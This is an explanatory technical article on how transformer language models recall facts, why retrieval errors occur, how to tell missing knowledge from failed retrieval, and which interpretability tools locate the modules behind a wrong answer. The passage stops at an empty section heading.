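# Correcting factual retrieval errors in language models by editing only the modules that cause them

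## How a language model recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training on large amounts of text leaves a good deal of factual knowledge in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a GPT model that, without a database or search engine, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle".

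Language models sometimes get a fact wrong even though their weights encode the right answer, because a step in the computation that should retrieve it fails. This is called a *retrieval error*. Researchers have tried to trace such errors to particular parts of the network and correct them by changing only those parts.

Researchers in this area usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Colosseum, is in the country of, Italy). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) builds its account of recall around the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", which is also the running example here. The correct next token is "Italy". A model could instead answer "Rome", which is associated with the Colosseum but is not a country, or "Spain", which is a country but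 the wrong one.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP, and neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

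$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because it is a sum, researchers can split the final prediction into contributions from single parts of the model, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and changing model behaviour. A *module* is any part whose contribution can be separated in this way, whether a layer, an MLP, an attention head or a neuron.

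The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get $m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's input pattern determines how strongly it responds, and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to that response. Many researchers therefore describe MLPs as key-value memories. For example, an MLP might receive a pattern for "Colosseum" and output a vector that carries information about Italy.

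Attention heads are the only modules that move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a weight for every token up to and including it, takes a weighted sum of their vectors, transforms the sum with its own matrices and adds the result to the current token's stream. Because information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, what the MLPs add at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the words that specify the question, "is in the country of", which come after it.

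After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers also apply the output matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to see which tokens would score highest at that point. This method is only approximate, especially in early layers, and several of the figures below depend on it.

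### Enrichment at the subject, extraction at the end

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and restores internal vectors one at a time, and found that MLPs in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then identified the steps of recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using for each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

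The first step is *enrichment*, in which the early MLPs add related information to the subject's vector. In the running example, they add Italy, Rome and much else to the vector at "Colosseum". Geva and colleagues listed the vector's 50 highest-scoring words at each layer and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The share fell by about 88% when they cancelled the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention there.

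*Extraction* comes second and happens at the last token, here "of". Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The critical layers for the relation came before those for the subject. So the last token first takes in the relation, and then attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject.

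The second step, extraction, selects the answer from many candidates in the subject's vector. When an attention block moved the answer to the top rank, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector. Attention blocks did this in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and MLPs in 31.3%, so attention is the main route but not the only one. Extraction also depends on earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention heads subject vectors from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

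*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a sequence much like this as the standard account, but newer work has complicated it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector has to pass through before the model can answer. For most facts, no single layer was enough. The sets averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers. In about 80% of cases, the search also found a second, deeper set that could do the same job. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models use these backup routes in ordinary operation, but their results contradict the idea that a fact is stored in a single MLP.

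The location also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that GPT and most Llama models fit the early-MLP account, while early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based ones. However, in one of their tests on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disabling the attention layer that had looked most important reduced the measured effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. Choe and colleagues think information bypassed the disabled attention layer, so they rely on a stronger blocking test. Either way, correcting a particular model requires locating the two steps in that model.

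### Several heads, one sum

A single attention head rarely determines the answer. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much each head in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, added to the logits of right and wrong answers, and which prompt words those contributions came from. *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it. *Relation heads* attend to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject is. *Mixed heads* do both, and the MLPs at the last token also raise the logits of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it is the only candidate that all of these components raise.

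Invented numbers make this concrete:

| Contribution to the logit of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Italy stands out only when the two rows are added. If these were the only three candidates, softmax would give Italy a probability of about 79%.

Subject heads are fairly indiscriminate. Chughtai and colleagues found that a head that extracts sports still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This doesn't cause an error as long as the other contributions outweigh it. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten predictions, so their findings about exactly what each component does are somewhat tentative.

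Other work supports the broad idea. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, found that candidate answers also build up at the last relation token, from the first layer to the middle-late ones, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a one-layer network without MLPs recalls facts using one subject head and one relation head. This proves that recall can be split between subject and relation heads, but it doesn't show that large trained models split it this way.

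### How recall goes wrong

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J by whether the right answer had appeared in the MLP outputs at the subject. They attributed an error to enrichment if the answer had not appeared there, and to extraction if it had.

The table can illustrate both failures. If enrichment fails and the vector at "Colosseum" carries nothing about Italy or Rome, the subject row drops to zero and Italy and Spain tie at 2. With any slight preference for Spain, the model still names a country because the relation heads work, but it names the wrong one. If enrichment works but the subject heads raise Rome's score by 5 instead of 2, Rome beats Italy by 5 to 4, even though the vector carries the information about Italy. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern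 in their extraction failures, where the subject tended to be more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

An enrichment failure, unlike an extraction failure, is not always a retrieval error. It is one if the MLPs add nothing about Italy because the stored pattern did not match this prompt, but they may also add nothing because training never stored the fact.

### Three ways to target a correction

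One option is to leave the whole model trainable and read the training loss at chosen layers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, compares only the final output with the right answer. Yu and colleagues added a term that looks inside:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\ell \in L_m} \log p_m^{\ell}(y) \;-\; \sum_{\ell \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{\ell}(y)}{p_a^{\ell}(y')}$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $y'$ is the model's wrong answer. The probabilities come from applying the output matrix directly to the MLP outputs ($p_m$) and attention outputs ($p_a$) of the chosen layers, $L_m$ and $L_a$. The first sum rewards MLPs for supplying "Italy", and the second rewards attention for giving "Italy" a higher probability than "Rome". The error signal enters the network at the chosen layers but travels down through every layer below, so the choice of layers does not determine which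 weights change.

*Selective fine-tuning* updates only chosen weights, such as the matrices of the heads that allow "Rome" to become the model's answer. It can use the ordinary loss. ROME, a rank-one edit from Meng and colleagues, also changes only chosen weights, but it calculates the change to one MLP matrix directly instead of training the matrix.

A *representation edit* changes activations while the model runs, for example by adding a vector to one head's output, and leaves the weights unchanged. Whoever runs the model can switch the edit off. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call training chosen parts "targeted optimization" and cover changes to activations under "amplitude manipulation" and "vector arithmetic". Strictly, a *targeted edit* is a change confined to located modules, which can be selective fine-tuning, a direct weight edit like ROME, or a representation edit. The layer-wise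 loss is a targeted edit only in a looser sense.

### Why target, and where an edit has to hold

The main reason to target the training is that fixing one answer can spoil others. *Specificity* is the share of previously correct answers that the model still gets right afterward. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Yu and colleagues found that Llama-2 kept 82.3% of its correct answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.5% with their layer-wise loss, which also repaired somewhat more of the errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to induce wrong answers, the layer-wise loss had no specificity advantage for Llama-2 or Pythia.

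A small edit can still cause errors in other answers. Liu and colleagues report that when ROME changes the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to British, the edited model also gives Britain-related answers about his wife and his other relationships. This happens because ROME acts at the last token of his name, before the relation (here, citizenship) has had any effect, so the change can reach every question about him.

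The other two reasons are more speculative at this stage. A correction with fewer adjustable parameters should need fewer examples to fit, and ROME does write in a new fact from a single statement. An engineer can also explain a change to a module with a known role, though the explanation is only as reliable as the localization behind it. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found are a reason to be careful about that localization.

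Any of these benefits may hold only for questions close to the ones used to make the edit. A test is *in-domain* if it uses the edited questions, paraphrases of them, or held-out questions from the same dataset and format. If the edit was made on "The Colosseum is in the country of", then "Which country is the Colosseum in?" is in-domain. A test is *out-of-domain* if it uses another dataset, answer format, language or kind of reasoning. Examples for the same edit are a multiple-choice version of the question, the question in Italian, and a question about which currency visitors to the Colosseum need. Yu and colleagues tested their repairs in-domain, on GPT-4's paraphrases of the training questions. On these, the layer-wise loss corrected 47.6% of Llama-2's Natural Questions errors, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

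## Telling missing knowledge from failed retrieval

An edit that repairs retrieval can help only if the model's weights already store the fact. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Spain" because training never taught it where the Colosseum is. Strengthening the heads that copy a country from the subject's vector won't correct the answer, because the vector doesn't contain the right country. Someone has to supply the fact in the prompt, through training, or with a direct edit such as ROME. Training on new facts can also make a model forget old ones.

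A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or failed to retrieve it. Looking inside the model doesn't always help, since an enrichment failure can have either cause. Several groups therefore test the model's behaviour by asking for the same fact in different ways and checking whether it ever answers correctly.

### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten questions about each. One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money.

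Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer should come ("along with bassist") and lets the model continue. The other gives the same text but ends with a direct question. Four more test whether the model knows the fact without that text. Two ask for the band's bassist, in different wordings, and two reverse the question, asking for the band that Paterson co-founded. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

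The model answers each question $q$ eight times. Its grade is the share of right answers, leaving out any that are too vague to mark:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

With $E_f$ for the two encoding questions about fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four knowledge questions, the definitions are:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

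A model encodes a fact if it passes either encoding question, and knows it only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the encoding questions without *thinking*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, because a thinking model might work out a fact that it doesn't store. They ran the knowledge questions both with and without thinking.

They tested 13 models: Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 (Pro and Flash), GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, and four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Here are the results for four of them, as percentages of all facts:

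| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both frontier models when the study began, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When answering without thinking enabled, they failed to recall about 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively, despite encoding them, so most of their errors are retrieval errors. Missing knowledge accounts for a larger share of errors in the open models, which are the ones outside researchers can edit. Over 40% of the facts that Gemma 3 27B never got right were not encoded, and for the 4B model the share was about two-thirds. Researchers who assume that all of an open model's errors are retrieval errors will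 often try to fix the retrieval of facts the model doesn't encode.

Rare facts were harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reversed questions for 74%.

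### What else could explain a right answer?

A fact counts as "encoded" if the model answers correctly when given a very helpful prompt, but a model can also do this for other reasons, most simply by guessing. For example, a paragraph about the monuments of Rome makes "Italy" easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to select only answers that the text doesn't give away. This seems to have mostly worked, since Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, encoded only 14.3% of the facts. Stronger models are better at guessing, though, so some of the 95% to 98% of facts they appear to encode may still be inferred from the text.

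The counting rule also matters, because passing one of two questions (encoding) is much easier than passing four of four (knowing). A model that passed each question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would "encode" $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts and "know" only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, even though no question is harder than any other. Real answers aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it encoded if we count only the direct questions, and about 35% if we count all four. The counting rule also exaggerates the contrast between a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall for rare facts.

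Reversed questions raise another problem, because both encoding questions test only the forward direction. A model that can recall the bassist from the band may not have stored the link from the bassist to the band. Calderon and colleagues argue that it has, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. I'm not convinced by the strong form of this inference, because the options include "Love and Money", and a model can check that option by recalling the band's bassist, which uses only the forward direction.

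Other explanations account for less. A second automatic grader agreed with the first on 98.2% of answers, and fewer than 0.5% of facts were classified as known without thinking but not encoded, which suggests that noise is low. A model may also be able to recite a Wikipedia passage without having a link from the band's name to the bassist that a short question could trigger. That still counts as a retrieval error, but there might be little for an edit at the subject to strengthen.

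The best evidence that models encode facts they fail to retrieve comes from comparing the same model's answers to the same four questions with and without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode.

### Why thinking recovers facts

Reasoning can help a language model recall a simple fact, such as the name of a band's bassist, even though the question doesn't require any. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found two causes of this effect.

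Reasoning helps the model recall facts partly by adding computation. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Reasoning also produces related facts that help the model reach the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without reasoning but correctly when it reasoned and listed the kings. With reasoning off, it also answered correctly when the researchers put the recalled facts in the prompt, after removing those that gave the answer away, but not when they used filler of similar length instead.

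However, the recalled facts can be wrong. On the same benchmark, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

The benefit of thinking also seems to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 to reason step by step, the larger versions were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right consistently. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that even models trained to reason don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

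### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

If a fact is missing, the obvious remedy is to train the model on it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects facts the model has already learned.

The study sorted facts with SLiCK, an existing method in which the model answers each question 20 times, each time after three randomly chosen example questions. A fact is *highly known* if the model's top answer is right every time, *maybe known* if it is right only sometimes, *weakly known* if the right answer appears but is never the top answer, and *unknown* if the right answer never appears. Of 3,530 test questions for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 46.6% were highly known, 32.4% maybe known, 5.3% weakly known and 15.8% unknown.

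Kaplan and colleagues then trained the model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy finished at 95.8%, so the damage came from the new facts and not from fine-tuning itself. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell more, from about 64% to 43%.

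Weakly known facts behaved differently, and they matter here because a model's errors on them are likely retrieval failures. Training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 15–17% to 4–5%, so a training set of familiar facts can make the hardest retrieval errors worse.

To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After training on a million invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. They explain this by treating the model as a key-value memory. In a simplified version, learning that new subject $j$ has answer $a$ changes the score of candidate $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

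$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the two subjects' vectors, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors of the two answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the subjects' vectors are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, while learning the same about a random code hardly affects it.

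Their remedy is *self-distillation*. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then add the new facts with a penalty for drifting from the copy's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's (the full version also includes a temperature setting). With this penalty, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training. Penalties on the weights protected held-out accuracy much less.

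If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, training only the attention layers also protects old facts. Held-out accuracy stayed at 93.1%, and the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. However, Kaplan and colleagues' appendices are inconsistent on this point. In a table, training the whole attention block protects old facts, but according to a passage elsewhere, only training a single attention matrix does. Both remedies also limited the drop in held-out accuracy on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. Accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training, though that test used only 229 questions.

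Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights, in which case training on unknown facts creates new retrieval errors.

### A procedure for sorting errors

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a first test that takes little compute: rephrase the question and check whether the model answers any version correctly. They tried 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, and found that about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30. Among 14 existing methods, those meant to correct errors worked far better on errors that some rephrasing fixed than on errors that no rephrasing fixed.

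Combining this test with the encoding questions and thinking gives a usable procedure:

1. Collect the questions that the model gets wrong with thinking off, always taking its most probable next token. Check the reference answers, and set aside replies that are only partly right or that admit uncertainty.
2. Ask each question again in about ten paraphrases that add no hints. Treat a reversed question as a separate item, since it has a different answer. A version in another language can also reveal a stored fact, although a failure there may be a translation error.
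3. If every paraphrase fails, give the model the source text up to the answer, with thinking still off.
4. Ask the original question again with thinking on, several times.

| What produces the right answer | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Some paraphrases | The fact is stored and a short question can reach it | Reword the prompt, or make a targeted edit if users write the prompts |
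| Source text and thinking, but no paraphrase | The fact is stored but hard to reach | More thinking at answer time, or a targeted edit if that is too slow or expensive |
| Source text only | The fact is probably stored, but neither short questions nor thinking reach it | A targeted edit, with less confidence that it will work |
| Thinking only | The model worked out the answer, or step 3 missed a stored fact | More thinking, with a check on the facts it uses |
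| Nothing | The fact is probably missing | New data, in the prompt or through training with self-distillation |

None of the three studies tried to repair errors sorted this way, so the recommendations for targeted edits are inferences from their results.

Lucky guesses are the main risk in step 2. If a model that knows nothing about a subject has a 10% chance of guessing its country on each paraphrase, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten. Success rates on Kim and colleagues' fixable questions were often close to that 10%, with medians of 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. Requiring several right answers and asking the same questions about invented subjects is therefore safer. If the model also places the invented Bergadena in Italy, its answer of "Italy" for the Colosseum is weak evidence that it knows where the Colosseum is.

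The opposite mistake is to treat a fact as missing because no prompt has retrieved it yet. Further prompts can only move errors out of the last row, so that row gives an upper limit on missing knowledge. The model's confidence doesn't show whether a fact is missing either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes errors that models make with high certainty even though they have the relevant knowledge.

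Sorting the errors also helps determine which facts go into an edit's training set. Facts from the last row should stay out because training on unknown facts does damage. The test set should include both weakly and highly known facts. Errors that a paraphrase fixes are the most useful for the next step because they provide a successful run and a failed run for the same fact. Comparing the two can show whether enrichment or extraction went wrong.

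## Finding the modules behind a wrong answer

If a model gets a fact right in one phrasing and wrong in another, its internal computation must differ between the two runs. *Localization* means identifying the modules responsible for that difference. Some tools only read the model's internal vectors, which can show that information is present. Others change a vector and measure the effect on the answer, which can show that the model uses the information. Researchers developed most of these tools on prompts that the model answers correctly, so applying them to errors takes extra care.

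### Reading the vectors

The simplest tool is the *logit lens*, the usual name for applying the output matrix $W_U$ to a vector $h_\ell$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Applying the lens to the last token at every layer gives a curve for each candidate answer. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Rome". If the curve for "Italy" never rises, the attention heads probably didn't extract the country. If "Italy" leads at layer 20 and "Rome" overtakes it at layer 27, the model extracted the right answer and later modules overrode it.

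However, the middle layers may hold information in a format that the output matrix can't read, so a low score for "Italy" doesn't prove that it is absent. The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U (W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Researchers fit the tuned lens's $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the prediction at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, that this can hide intermediate steps. When the final prediction is wrong, the tuned lens may therefore make the wrong answer seem to arise earlier than it did.

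A newer version, the *Jacobian lens*, multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix of average derivatives, which estimate how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer's vectors. It measures which tokens a vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative in layers about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. All three lenses work on single tokens, so a multi-token answer like "Love and Money" is hard to recognize.

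A *linear probe* can look for a property instead of a token. It is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's vectors:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

Researchers might train a probe to predict a landmark's country from the vector at the last token of its name. If the probe was trained only on other landmarks and predicts "Italy" at "Colosseum" during the failed run, enrichment probably worked. But the probe could have memorized its training data or learned that landmarks with Latin-sounding names tend to be in Italy. To check for memorization, researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. An accuracy of 85% on real countries provides very little evidence if the accuracy on random ones is 80%. This control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on how the names sound.

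Even a good probe only shows that the information is available. *Amnesic probing* tests whether the model uses it by removing the probe's direction $w$ from the vector:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If removing a direction lowers the probability of "Italy", the model was probably using that direction, though the removal can also damage other information. If the probability doesn't change, the model may have used a copy of the information elsewhere. The test is also less useful in a failed run, where the probability of "Italy" is already low and can't fall much further.

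### Causal tracing and the fractional effect

Patching experiments replace a vector and run the rest of the model as usual. In general, the effect of replacing the activations of modules $S$ with reference values $\tilde{h}_S$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ and $M$ turns that output into one number. For errors, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one is a sensible choice of $M$. The probability of "Italy" alone could rise while "Rome" rises even more.

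Causal tracing compares three runs of the model: a normal run, a run with random noise added to the subject's embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and a noised run with a single vector restored from the normal run. If restoring that vector brings back the right answer, the vector carried enough information to produce it.

The size of the effect depends on how confident the model was to begin with. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore divide it by the largest possible recovery:

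$$\text{fractional tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one of their examples, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and only 0.001 after the noise. If restoring a vector raised it to 0.45 (an invented value), the result would be

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = \frac{0.449}{0.922} \approx 0.49$$

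So restoring this vector would undo about half of the damage, but the vector wouldn't necessarily hold half of the fact. The same information passes through many layers, and restoring it at layer 10 could have much the same effect as restoring it at layer 15, so the fractions for different layers can add up to more than 1.

Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

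They also checked whether the early vectors matter in themselves or because of what later MLPs do with them. When they restored an early vector but held the subject's MLP outputs at their noised values, the vector lost its effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. This suggests that the early vectors help mainly by giving the middle MLPs a usable input.

Average tracing results can be misleading about a single fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Existing editing methods work well at layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts, restoring other layers had the strongest effect, for example layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Tracing also locates these effects only roughly, because in practice researchers restore several adjacent layers together. Hase and colleagues restored five by default and ten in the Space Needle example.

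Restoring a vector tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer. To test whether a module is necessary, researchers remove its output and check whether the model still gives the right answer. The two tests can give different results when there are backup routes like those Hochman and colleagues found, because either of two routes may be sufficient while neither is necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of modules that researchers identify typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

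### From modules to connections

*Path patching* changes only the connection between two modules, whereas patching a whole module affects everything that depends on it. For example, path patching could replace what one attention head receives from a middle MLP at "Colosseum" and leave that MLP's output unchanged everywhere else. This can reveal that the MLP supplies "Italy" but the head doesn't use it, which a test of either module alone might miss.

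The disadvantage is the number of connections. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads and one MLP each, which makes 1,056 modules and over half a million pairs in which one module can feed the other. *Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects together. It multiplies the change in what passes along each connection by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change there:

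$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what module $i$ sends to module $j$. The method needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many connections there are.

Attribution patching's estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, which can be badly wrong for attention. If a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them a share $p$, the sensitivity of that share to that token's attention score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when the share is 99%. A head that attends almost entirely to the wrong word can therefore look unimportant, even though redirecting it would correct the answer. Attribution patching works best for making a shortlist, which researchers can then test with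 real patches.

Most of these methods also average over many prompts of the same type, which reduces noise but can hide a failure that occurs with only one phrasing. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have recently extended attribution patching to single prompts, which suits retrieval errors better.

### Neurons and sparse features

Localization can identify single neurons as well as layers and heads, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated facts. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 9,216 neurons each, about 240,000 in total, which is probably far fewer than the number of facts it stores. Changing a neuron to correct the Colosseum's country could therefore affect unrelated answers.

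*Sparse autoencoders* try to separate these overlapping signals. An autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as being in Italy. To remove a feature, researchers set its value to zero and replace the original vector with the new reconstruction.

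Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons on facts in two Gemma 2 models. They removed the most active ones and measured how much of the right answer's probability disappeared:

| What they removed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected by an earlier method | 45% | 43% |
| Features of the MLP's neuron activations | 73% | 78% |
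| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, since both concern activity inside the MLP. The residual stream also contains everything earlier layers added, so removing part of it should do more damage. An imperfect reconstruction can also change the answer before anyone removes a feature.

Features were also easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues had another language model explain each unit and predict when it would be active. For the 2B model, the predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.63 for residual-stream features and 0.18 for neurons. But autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, so a feature found once may not be a stable part of the model. A feature also doesn't correspond to a separate block of weights, so it suits representation edits better than selective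 fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues studied how models express facts in general, so their results don't show that features are better for finding the causes of errors.

### When there is no correct run

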